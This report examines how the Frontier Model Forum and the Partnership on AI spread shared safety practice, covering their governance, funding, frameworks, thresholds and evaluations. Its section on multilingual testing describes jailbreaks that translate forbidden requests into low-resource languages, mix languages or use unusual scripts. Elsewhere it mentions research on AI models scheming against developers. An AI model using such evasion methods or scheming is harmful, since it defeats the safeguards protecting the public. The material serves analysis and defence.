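# The Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI as channels for shared safety practice

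## What the two bodies are and how practice could pass through them

The Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI are non-profit organisations in which companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) work out shared definitions, guidance and proposed practices for making it safe. The Forum was founded in July 2023 and admits only developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. It also runs a confidential exchange of threat information between its members. The Partnership was founded in September 2016 and has a much wider membership of about 140 partners, most of which are universities, charities and campaigning groups rather than companies. Neither body is a regulator or can fine a company for ignoring its advice, so their influence depends on companies choosing to follow what they publish, or on governments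 later turning it into rules.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 and announced Chris Meserole as its executive director three months later, according to the dates in the Forum's *Publications* list. Meserole had no staff until March 2024, according to the Forum's first tax return, which is available on Siviq, a site that republishes US non-profit filings. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Both had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of putting safety measures into development, the Forum wrote when it announced them.

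The Frontier Model Forum sets out three mandates in *Our mission*: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. Its main concern is severe harm to public safety, above all from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks. The Partnership spends much of its time on discrimination and the effect of AI on jobs, which are outside the Forum's focus.

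The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and business leagues. Unlike a charity, it may serve the common interests of its industry. The Forum says that it provides public benefits and does not lobby. Its publications include five comments to US government bodies and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. Such work does not necessarily count as lobbying in law, but it lets the member firms present their views jointly to the US government.

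A company that wants to join has to meet three criteria, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page spells out.

- **Capability.** The firm must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. For this purpose a frontier model is one that outperforms, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities, every other model in wide use for at least 12 months. A firm somewhat behind the leader can therefore qualify, and the Forum chose the broad definition for that reason.
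- **Track record.** The firm must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must show that it reviews safety throughout a model's life, in a process that can delay or suspend deployment. It must also support safety research, including evaluations by third parties.
- **Contribution.** The firm must take part in workshops and other activities, and must commit to at least three years of financial support.

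The second criterion is demanding on paper, because a firm must already do much of what the Forum promotes before it can join. This makes it harder to credit the Forum with its members' good practices. The criteria cover only entry and include no procedure for expelling a member whose standards slip.

Each member firm of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director. The six directors listed in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* all work for the member firms, so no academic, official or campaigner has a seat. Five have titles in policy, public affairs or responsible AI: Michael Sellitto is head of global affairs at Anthropic, Owen Larter heads frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind, Polina Zvyagina directs AI policy and governance at Meta, Natasha Crampton is chief responsible AI officer at Microsoft, and Sasha Baker heads national security policy at OpenAI. The sixth, Nicole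 Foster, is director of global AI and machine learning at Amazon's cloud business. These directors can commit their companies to a public position, which a researcher usually cannot do, but their job is also to look after their companies' standing with governments.

The Forum reports operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in fiscal year 2025, funded by fees from member firms. With six members, the 2025 figure averages $500,000 each. Its tax return for the year to June 2024 shows $2,000,000 in membership dues, which is the same average if only the four founders paid. The Forum spent about half of that, $1,026,420, including $202,278 on legal fees, as one might expect of a body in which competitors meet. These budgets probably understate the effort, because specialists at the member firms do some of the drafting. Still, $500,000 is a trivial sum for companies of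 this size, so paying it is little evidence of how seriously they take safety.

It is unclear whether Meta still belongs to the Forum in late 2026. Meta was a member when the Forum compiled its annual report, which covers events up to November 2025. The Forum has since released a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks (reproducible techniques that get around a model's safeguards) and invited public comments on it until 21 December 2026. The announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, included statements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Meta. The Forum did not mention a departure, and a company can have many reasons for not supplying a quotation.

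### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership began as a coalition of technology companies, civil-society organisations and academic institutions. Apple, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft first funded it with multi-year grants, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page. Its first board had six directors from the companies and six from non-profits. Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI, joined the board in January 2017, according to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017). OpenAI was a non-profit research company at the time, so he presumably held one of the non-profit seats. Amodei now runs Anthropic, which is on the Forum's 2025 board. The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* lists the other five firms on that board as partners, but not Anthropic.

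The rest of that list is varied. It includes the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the free-speech group Article 19, the Associated Press and the BBC, UNICEF, university centres on several continents, the Korean government's AI safety institute, JPMorganChase, and Ingka, the main operator of IKEA stores. Businesses make up perhaps a fifth of the names. Thirteen partners joined the Partnership on AI in 2025, and five more joined in April 2026, including the law firm DLA Piper and MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. An organisation applies to join, and the board votes on the application. Businesses that join then make an annual charitable contribution.

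The Partnership is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a charity in US law that must serve the public rather than an industry. Its stated mission is to bring together diverse voices so that developments in AI have good outcomes for people and society. Partnership on AI's *Form 990* (2026), its tax return for 2024, lists five areas of work: labour and the economy; media integrity; fairness, transparency and accountability; the documentation of machine-learning systems; and safety-critical AI. Safety in the Forum's sense is thus one area among five. The Partnership had 28 employees in 2024.

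The Partnership on AI's bylaws require as many directors from companies as from non-profit organisations. Its *Our Team* roster, which predates a round of appointments in 2025, lists 18 directors, nine from each group if the BBC counts as a non-profit. Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each had a director on the board, and Microsoft's Natasha Crampton also sat on the Frontier Model Forum's board. The directors approve the Partnership's overall strategy but do not decide the content or outcome of particular projects. The Partnership presents this rule as a safeguard for findings that conflict with its founding companies' profits.

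For most of the Partnership's history, its chair came from a technology company. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* lists Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as chair in every filing from 2017 to 2023, and Jerremy Holland of Apple followed him. In March 2026 the Partnership appointed Jatin Aythora of the BBC as chair, with two vice-chairs, one from Capital One and one from research. None of the three works for a frontier developer.

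The Partnership took in $9.0 million in 2024, about three times the Forum's income for fiscal 2025, and spent $8.4 million. In each of the previous five years it had spent more than it received, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million at the end of 2018 to $6.6 million at the end of 2023. The Partnership attributes 53% of its 2025 revenue to companies and 47% to philanthropy. In May 2026 it announced another $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled philanthropic fund (Partnership on AI, 2026).

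A calculation in the 2024 return gives a better idea of how far the Partnership depends on a few large donors. US charities must add up the amounts by which individual donors exceeded 2% of total support over five years. For the Partnership, that threshold was about $700,000, and the amounts above it came to $15.0 million, or 45% of the $33.3 million it received in contributions from 2020 to 2024. These donors' full share is higher, since the first $700,000 from each is not counted. The return does not name them, so they may be companies or foundations. Corporate money comes as general support, which no company may earmark for a project. This prevents a company from paying for a particular paper, but it does less to address the less direct pressure on any organisation that would have to cut staff if two or three donors left.

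### Frameworks, thresholds and evaluations

Much of the advice at issue concerns frontier AI frameworks, also called safety frameworks. A frontier AI framework is a company's published policy stating which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of capability. The company promises that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, certain protections will be in place before the company goes further. It does not promise to stop at a certain date or model size. The company itself writes the policy, judges whether it has met the condition, and can revise the text. Between July 2024 and August 2025, the Forum published four short issue briefs setting out definitions or early practices, and four longer technical reports on how firms put frameworks into effect.

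The condition in such a policy is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which the framework calls for more testing or stronger safeguards. Suppose a company sets its threshold at the point where a model could give someone with basic scientific training real help in making a known biological weapon. Ordinary safeguards suffice below that point, but above it the company might have to guard the model's files against theft, block a range of biological questions and bring in outside testers. When the company takes these steps depends on how it interprets "real help". Two firms can publish the same threshold and act on it at different times, and a threshold set too high will trigger protections only after the danger has arrived. This is the main reason shared definitions could matter in practice.

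A company runs safety evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. Some test capability, meaning what harm the model could help a determined misuser do, often with its refusals switched off. Others test safeguards, meaning how hard it is to get past the refusals. One capability test, which received money from the Forum's AI Safety Fund for outside research, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology experiments, some with photographs or microscope images. A high score on it does not establish whether a novice could build anything, and a model may score low only because the testers did not try hard to draw out what it knows. Deciding whether a score means that a model has crossed the threshold therefore takes judgement, and this is another area where companies could either share a method or each use their own.

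### How a practice could travel

Before releasing a model, for example, a company might test a copy without safeguards to see the worst that could result from a theft or a successful jailbreak. The first company to do this starts for its own reasons and may not describe the work publicly, so the origin of a practice is often harder to date than its later history.

Next, a working group describes the practice. The Forum's group on biological risk held bi-monthly meetings with experts from inside and outside the member firms, and three issue briefs drew on those meetings. People at such meetings learn what their counterparts do, which may be more useful than the resulting document. Details can also be lost at this stage, because a firm has reason to withhold a practice that gives it an advantage or exposes a weakness, and wording that every member can accept will tend to stay close to what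 every member already does.

Then the body publishes a text. By the end of July 2026 the Forum had issued 18 briefs and five technical reports. Eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in the title, and this tentative tone makes it easy for a company to agree with one and change nothing. But publication also brings the practice to people who took no part in the discussions, such as a start-up without a safety team, a developer in China or an official drafting a rule.

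Other firms may adopt the practice. Any evidence of this would be in their frameworks and the safety reports they release with new models. It is easy to find firms that have adopted the wording, since a definition is quick to copy. Outsiders can rarely see everything a firm does to follow the practice, which includes running the test on each new model, on time, and acting on a bad result.

Finally, a government may require the practice or ask for it, and in the United States the two differ widely. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary four-point plan at the White House on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the plan as a sign that the country will stay with self-regulation. Nvidia and xAI were not Forum members in 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft,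 which were, did not sign. Officials can evidently reach developers without going through the Forum.

A practice need not take these steps in order. The Partnership can start from a civil-society partner's complaint rather than a company's existing practice, so that the text is written before anyone follows it. A government can copy a single firm's framework and skip both bodies. Since March 2025, the Forum's members have also had an agreement to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A warning shared this way may change what a firm does without producing any public text.

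### Three readings of the result

People disagree about what the two bodies achieve. The most favourable view is that they lead firms to adopt useful practices that the firms would otherwise have adopted later or not at all. If so, after one of the bodies publishes a document, firms should make changes that take substantial money or time, such as delaying a release, paying for a review by someone outside the company, or adding a test that takes weeks of staff time. These changes should also be larger among members than among comparable non-members.

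A more sceptical reading is that the bodies provide reputational cover, meaning that companies get credit for responsibility by belonging, without a matching change in conduct. If so, firms would join and carry on as before, the bodies would publish texts loose enough that every member already complies, and companies would cite their membership when critics or legislators press them. Similar doubts led the digital-rights group Access Now to resign from the Partnership in 2020.

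Other critics think the bodies do have effects, mainly to the benefit of their largest members. If they are right, the bodies' texts should match what the large firms already do, burden their rivals, and omit subjects on which the large firms would rather not have a rule. For example, a required team of biosecurity specialists might take up a tenth of a small developer's staff but a negligible share of a giant's. This view has become somewhat more topical because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes.

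Some of the evidence will fit more than one of the three readings. Every member of the Forum has published guidelines on severe risks, but this proves nothing about the Forum's influence, because publishing them is a condition of entry. A text that matches one firm's earlier practice is only weak evidence against the favourable reading, since on the path described above every practice begins in some firm. It matters more whether the slower firms changed. Even a clear change after publication could have another cause, such as a new law or a public scandal that pushed all developers at once. Comparing members with non-members helps, but with six members and a handful of serious developers outside the Forum, the comparison can only be suggestive.

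These readings can also be true at the same time. A test that began at the richest company may suit that company and be expensive for a smaller competitor, yet still make the competitor's model safer. A firm may change its conduct on biological risk because of what it learned in a working group, and in the same year get credit for its membership in another field where it has changed nothing. The answer may also differ between the two bodies, because one has only its own members' executives on its board and the other has to fill half its seats from non-profits. A verdict on either organisation as a whole is therefore less informative than the history of a particular practice, including which firm began it, what the text added, and who then did something they had not done before.

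## How the Forum describes safety evaluations and company risk frameworks

Between October 2023 and July 2026, the Forum published eleven general texts on how to test frontier models and what companies should do with the results. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes the purpose of its working groups as advancing "shared understandings", a more modest aim than setting a standard. According to the Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page, the group on company frameworks publishes a text only after a review to ensure that it contributes "constructively" to safety practice.

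### First definitions

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. By 2023 AI companies were using the term for many different activities. In *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), the Frontier Model Forum defined red teaming for frontier models as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure.

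Each of the four founders then described one of its own exercises. Microsoft had more than 20 of its experts probe the raw GPT-4 model. Later, more than 50 tested Bing Chat, the search assistant that used GPT-4, in weekly rounds. OpenAI recruited 41 researchers and professionals to test GPT-4. Google DeepMind used one language model to write questions for another, and found about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who examined whether its model could help someone cause biological harm.

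The definition is wide enough to cover all four of these quite different kinds of test. The Forum did not say how much red teaming is enough, who should do it or what a company should do about a bad result. Microsoft also did not mention the threats and insults that Bing Chat produced after its launch in February 2023, although other companies could have learned from what its testers missed. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) criticised the vagueness of the term "red teaming" in government policy and quoted the Forum's own remark that the term's meaning was unclear.

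The Forum moved from definitions to advice in July 2024 with *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which makes six recommendations based on interviews and workshops at the member firms. It advises evaluators to consult experts on the risk in question and to test the whole product as well as the underlying model, because filters change what users get. They should try many wordings of each question, since a model may refuse to explain how to make an explosive device yet answer a question about homemade fireworks. Tests should cover both ordinary use and deliberate attack. When evaluators publish, they can release some of the test questions and keep the rest secret, so that outsiders can judge the test without future models memorising it.

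The Forum also advised evaluators to consider marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. If a web search yields instructions for an explosive, a model that repeats them adds little risk. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of AI, but it also allows a company to release a dangerous model if something equally dangerous is already available.

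In November 2024 the Forum turned to company policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists five things that a frontier AI framework should contain:

1. the severe risks that the company will look for;
2. the thresholds at which those risks call for stronger safeguards, with reasons for choosing them;
3. the process for assessing whether a model has reached a threshold;
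4. the protections that the company will apply at each threshold;
5. the arrangements for checking compliance and for changing the framework.

The Forum was firmest about what happens when a model passes a threshold for which the company has no effective safeguards. The company then commits to appropriate action, such as restricting further development and public release. The Forum was much less definite about when to reassess risk. It suggested that a company might do so after every two-, four- or sixfold increase in capability, but did not explain how to measure such an increase.

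### The taxonomy of evaluations

The Frontier Model Forum published its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* in December 2024 because companies' tests differed so much in method, purpose and terminology. The taxonomy first sorts tests by method. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically, so that testers can compare models and repeat the test over time. In red-teaming, testers, usually human experts, imitate a particular attacker and may find risks that nobody had thought to put into a benchmark. A controlled trial measures people instead of models, comparing a group that works with the AI system to one that works without it.

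The Forum's second classification is by objective. Maximal capability evaluations test a model without guardrails. Testers can use every available tool, including fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and scaffolding (software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks). Safeguard evaluations test the model with its guardrails in place. In some, testers look for any jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards, while others cover a single field, such as help with creating new pathogens. The company should expect to repeat safeguard evaluations when it changes the training data or the safeguards, gives the model a new tool or builds it into a larger system.

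Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of dangerous questions without guardrails and 2% with them. The first figure indicates how much harm a thief could do with the stolen model, and the second indicates how much an ordinary user could do through the company's website. If the company publishes only the second figure, readers learn little about the risk from theft.

Uplift studies have a third objective, to measure how much more people can do with the model than without it. In the Forum's example, one group gets a frontier model and the other gets only web search, and both attempt steps of a protocol for making a pathogen. If 30% of the first group complete a step and 20% of the second do, the uplift is 10 percentage points, which is a direct measure of marginal risk. The two classifications overlap here, because an uplift study is normally a controlled trial. The Forum's summary table compares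 only the other two objectives.

The taxonomy uses the word "should" once and never uses "must". It says that maximal capability evaluations should start from a specific attacker, such as someone who has stolen a model but lacks the computing power or data to retrain it much, instead of an adversary with unlimited resources. The choice of attacker can decide the result, and the Forum left that choice to each company, along with which tests to run, how long to spend on them and what score counts as dangerous. The Forum promised a brief on the depth and frequency of testing, but its list of publications to July 2026 contains none with that title.

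The Forum published its own definition of red teaming in October 2023, but within fourteen months it was instead quoting the definition in a US executive order from the same month.

### Thresholds, assessments and mitigations

The Frontier Model Forum compared four kinds of threshold in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A compute threshold depends on how much computation went into training. It is easy to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless, so the Forum recommended it only as a first filter. A risk threshold sets an acceptable probability for a given amount of harm, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour, but AI has no comparable record of failures from which to calculate the probability. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two, and most companies use them. An outcome-based threshold is met if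 the model would uniquely enable a scenario leading to a specified disaster.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the first in a series of technical reports that followed, describes three ways to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive. A relative capability assessment compares the model with an older one that the company has already judged safe. If the new model is consistently weaker on relevant benchmarks, the company may not need to assess it further. Otherwise, the company can carry out a bottleneck assessment, which tests for the particular skills that experts think an attacker lacks. If the model supplies those skills, the company can run a threat simulation, in which people attempt a long stretch of a simulated attack with and without the model. The Forum added that any other method that rigorously connects evidence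 to conclusions "may be equally valid".

In June 2025 the Forum distinguished two thresholds that companies' frameworks had described in different terms. "Enabling capability threshold" is its name for the familiar capability threshold. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" determines whether a company can go ahead once it has added safeguards. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) shows that the six members measured risk against different baselines. Anthropic used the tools available in 2023 as a fixed reference for its initial assessments. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compared a model with whatever else was currently available. OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a competitor had released a similar model without comparable protection, provided OpenAI said so publicly and remained more protective than the competitor.

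A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls risk creep. If ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 5% over what was possible before, no single release looks alarming, but together they raise it by 63%. A fixed baseline would reveal the cumulative increase, but it would also hold back a careful company while others proceed. The Forum described both problems and called for harmonised practice, without choosing a baseline.

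Twelve days later, the Frontier Model Forum published *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), on the protections themselves. It covers removing dangerous knowledge from a model, training the model to refuse, detecting misuse automatically, controlling who has access, and helping outsiders defend themselves. The Forum acknowledged that a small amount of fine-tuning may restore knowledge that developers have tried to erase, and that a model may work out dangerous information from harmless material. It did not recommend a minimum combination of protections, reasoning that a model anyone can download needs different measures from one that people use through a company's servers.

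### Third-party assessments

The fourth report in the Frontier Model Forum's series, *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), describes three possible functions for reviews by people outside the company. The first is confirmation, or checking the company's own work. Assessors can rerun important tests, especially those with results that were surprising or close to a threshold. They can review the method and ask, for instance, whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only an ability to solve puzzles. They can also review the whole argument from the test results to the decision to release. The Forum acknowledged that each approach has limits. Reruns are expensive, a review of methods cannot catch errors that appear only when the test runs, and a review of documents shows how the safeguards were designed to work, which may differ from how they perform under attack.

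The Forum uses the term "robustness" for assessments in which outsiders use their own methods. It mentioned METR, a research organisation that tests whether models can do AI research autonomously, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming against its developers. This category also includes adversarial testers, who try to break the safeguards. In "supplementation", outside specialists design tests for the company's internal use or provide extra staff at busy times, but they need not judge any of the company's claims.

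This breadth weakens the term, because a company that hired a biologist to help write its own test questions could truthfully report a third-party contribution to its safety work. The Forum even allowed sufficiently independent company staff to do open-ended assessments, although they are not a third party in any ordinary sense.

Access to the model largely determines what an assessor can find. The Forum recognised that rerunning an evaluation may require a nearly identical model and full documentation, and that a version with limited safety training may help reveal underlying capabilities. Yet it recommended providing "only the minimum information necessary", and the company decides how much that is, as well as whether to commission an assessment, when and in how much depth. The Forum suggested that checking the company's existing work may be enough for a model far from any threshold, while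 a model near one "might benefit" from independent methods as well. It did not propose a minimum period for testing, or require a company to publish the findings or act on them. It listed funding, levels of access and the sharing of results as matters for future work.

### Cyberattacks and languages other than English

In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum identified two thresholds on which it saw a consensus. A model reaches the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can conduct an entire attack without human intervention.

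The Forum also printed the six companies' own thresholds side by side, and these seem to show less consensus. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker. Google DeepMind's covers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale, and doesn't mention novices or automation. Meta includes mass fraud. Microsoft has four levels and OpenAI has two. Several thresholds depend on whether help is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum conceded that each developer still has to judge what these words mean.

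The companies' cyber tests have even less in common. The Forum listed nine public benchmarks that members had cited in their technical documents. Seven were each cited by only one member, and none was cited by more than three. Microsoft cited only one benchmark on the list, and no other member cited it. The list is incomplete, so it may miss some overlap, but it suggests that outsiders would often have struggled to compare two companies' results.

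In July 2026 the Forum addressed the limited range of languages in its members' own safety testing. Most safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks are especially concentrated in English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes how attackers can exploit this by translating a forbidden request into a language with little safety training, mixing languages in one prompt or writing in an unusual script. It cites a joint exercise in which government institutes, led by Singapore's, translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The exercise found that safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, and that automatic grading by language models differed materially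 from the judgement of human experts, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

The Forum suggested three tiers of coverage: full testing in high-priority languages, basic testing in others, and a minimum level of safety for languages with few resources. It did not say which languages belong in which tier. It also said companies should publish results for each language instead of one overall score, and should use native speakers who know the technical field.

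### Must, should and may

The Forum's reports use "must" mostly for outsiders and tests. In the report on third-party assessments, assessors must keep their independence and show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it, whereas developers "may engage" assessors. The June 2025 report on thresholds uses "developers must" when describing the difficulty of planning ahead without becoming too speculative, but nobody could check whether a company had complied. Under a clearer obligation in the cyber report, developers must verify that their safeguards reduce risk to acceptable levels, though the company defines "acceptable".

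In its issue briefs, the Forum often uses "should", usually to say what an evaluation or a framework should do. For example, frameworks should define clear thresholds and explain why they were chosen. The Forum often adds "as appropriate" to advice about disclosure or oversight. In the cyber report, it addresses companies more directly, saying they should map the steps of an attack and write detailed scenarios. It uses "may" or equivalent wording for many of the decisions that take the most money or time, such as whether to bring in outsiders and which protections to apply.

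The Forum has good reason to be cautious, because the methods are new and a rule that required a particular benchmark in 2024 would soon have become useless as models reached near-perfect scores. But this does not explain why the obligations are so uneven. The Forum was confident enough to state what assessors must do to protect a company's secrets, yet it did not state what access a company must give them.

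### Which way influence ran

The framework format came from outside the Forum. In September 2023 METR described a "responsible scaling policy", in which a developer states what capabilities it can handle safely and when it would be too dangerous to continue. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) calls for limits, protections, evaluation, a planned response and accountability. According to AISafety.info, Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind the same month, and OpenAI followed before the end of the year. In October 2023, when the Forum had only just appointed its director, the UK government recommended preset risk thresholds, specific protections for each and a readiness to pause if those protections were not in place.

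Governments then turned the format into a shared commitment at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish frameworks. That September, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs, and that 13 others intended to by February 2025. The Frontier Model Forum reported that 12 major developers, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, had published frameworks by April 2025.

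The Frontier Model Forum published its brief on framework components more than a year after the first company frameworks and six months after the Seoul summit. The brief's footnotes linked the five components to the numbered Seoul commitments and referred readers to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which had already compared the companies' policies. The brief did not repeat one of METR's original points, that voluntary commitments would probably be insufficient to contain the risks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft may have found the brief useful in the following months, but the Seoul deadline is enough to explain when they published their own frameworks.

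The Forum's part differs from one idea to the next.

| Idea | Where it came from | What the Forum did |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks with thresholds and matching protections | METR and Anthropic in 2023, then Seoul | Recorded it under five headings |
| Outcome-based thresholds | Meta's text of 3 February 2025 | Recorded it four days later |
| Two stages of thresholds | Members' frameworks, under various names | Harmonised the terms |
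| Baselines for measuring risk | Members' conflicting policies | Recorded the disagreement |
| Three types of capability assessment | Members' existing tests | Apparently devised the grouping |
| Three functions of third-party assessment | Existing reviews, with parallels in other industries' standards | Apparently devised the grouping |
| Language tiers for weapons and cyber tests | A need recognised in the New Delhi commitments of February 2026 | Proposed a practice that hardly existed |

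### The value of recording

Writing down what companies already do can still be useful. Amazon uses the term "critical capability thresholds", Google "critical capability levels" and Anthropic "capability thresholds", and it helps an official comparing them to know that they mean roughly the same thing. A developer new to the subject gets a list of components, a sequence of tests and a frank account of which protections fail, without repeating the years of work behind them. The side-by-side tables also show disagreements that few people would otherwise notice, such as how little two companies' cyber thresholds have in common.

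The Forum's treatment of autonomous AI fits the main objection, that consensus wording stays close to what every member already does. In November 2024 the Forum saw no broad agreement on including risks from increasingly autonomous systems in frameworks. By June 2025 it described a consensus emerging around weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, but it reported only that each member covered at least two of the three, so a company could leave one out and still fit the description.

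The objection applies less well to the brief on languages, in which the Forum asked for tests that few companies had and that would be expensive to build. The Forum had more freedom there, perhaps because better tests in Telugu do not oblige anyone to delay a release. A common baseline for risk or an agreed definition of "significant" help could force a delay. In February 2026, more than two years after the first frameworks, the Forum was still describing that definition as a future task.

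## How the Forum built common terms for biological risk

Five of the 18 issue briefs that the Forum had published by July 2026 are about biology. They come from its AI-Bio working group, in which biosafety specialists from the member firms meet every two months with outside experts in fields such as virology, bioengineering and pandemic preparedness. According to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page, experts must review each text before publication, because writing about AI and biological weapons can give attackers ideas.

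### Sorting the tests

The Frontier Model Forum began by sorting the tests that companies already ran. It published its taxonomy of biological evaluations in December 2024, on the same day as its general taxonomy. Both group tests by method (benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials), and the biological taxonomy also classifies them by what they measure.

- **Scientific knowledge** covers general facts and concepts in biology.
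- **Scientific reasoning** covers research tasks with several steps, such as reviewing the literature or interpreting a graph.
- **Hazardous biological knowledge** is the detailed knowledge that someone would need at a particular step in making a weapon. It includes tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that lets an experienced scientist see why an experiment has failed.
- **Automated processes** are steps that the model carries out itself instead of advising a person.

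The Forum divided the hazardous category into six steps, from the first idea for a weapon to increasing the effects of an attack. A company that matches its tests to these steps may find several for one step and none for another. The Forum said it would next match particular threats to the taxonomy to find such gaps, but none of its four later briefs on biology contains the result. It may have left the result out because a list of gaps would also show attackers where companies were not looking.

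An appendix lists 18 public documents that describe or mention biological tests. Twelve involved benchmarks, six involved red-teaming and six involved a controlled study. Nine came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI, and none came from Amazon or Microsoft, although the Forum said the list was incomplete.

### A threshold for help to novices

In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum addressed how capable a model must be before a company should worry. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the six member firms' frameworks and finds slight variations on one core threshold. A model reaches this threshold by "significantly enabling" people "with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats", compared with other available resources. The Forum did not treat crossing the threshold as proof that an attack had become feasible, because an attacker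 would still need a laboratory and materials.

The common threshold's wording is closest to that of Anthropic's threshold, which the Forum printed in an appendix with the other five. Anthropic's refers to people with "basic STEM backgrounds" (science, technology, engineering or mathematics) and to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons. The common threshold therefore probably began as Anthropic's text, and the reference to a science background was loosened so that the other firms could accept it.

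The agreement is also looser than it first appears. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns an attacker with few resources, who could still be an expert. Amazon's requires that a model enable a non-expert to "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. Microsoft has one level for helping someone with a science education and a higher one for helping someone with little skill. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's baseline is 2023. A model could plausibly cross one company's threshold months before another's.

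The Forum was more specific about evidence. It listed five abilities that would strongly suggest a model had crossed the threshold, if the model were significantly better at them than the alternatives:

1. reasoning like an expert about possible biological threats;
2. helping someone acquire materials and equipment;
3. helping with design, for example by correcting a failing laboratory protocol;
4. helping with release;
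5. carrying out biological research on its own.

The Forum suggested that expert red-teamers are best placed to judge a model's ideas, and that an uplift study can show whether novices solve laboratory problems more often with the model's help. It said that no single test would be enough and that nobody yet knew which combination would be.

The case that a model increases biological risk would be strong if it beat virologists on a troubleshooting benchmark, specialists rated its advice as highly as a colleague's, and novices who used it finished laboratory work twice as often as novices with only a search engine. The risk is harder to judge when benchmark and laboratory results point in different directions, as they did in research funded by the Forum.

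### Paying for shared tests

The Forum also influences practice by paying outsiders to build tests. Its four founding companies set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum says the fund is worth $12 million. In its first round, the fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive AI behaviour.

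In late 2025, a second round of grants provided more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals and listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Faculty AI received money to automate red-teaming for biosecurity, and the California Institute of Technology to detect biological threats that mimic proteins. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is building tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

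The fund has become less independent of the companies. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran it until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the money directly since then, according to its *AI Safety Fund* page. The Forum's board consists only of employees of member firms, and it now funds some of the tests that those firms will face. One grant in the second round went to Apollo Research for monitors that detect scheming by frontier AI agents, so the round does not look like an attempt to buy easy tests.

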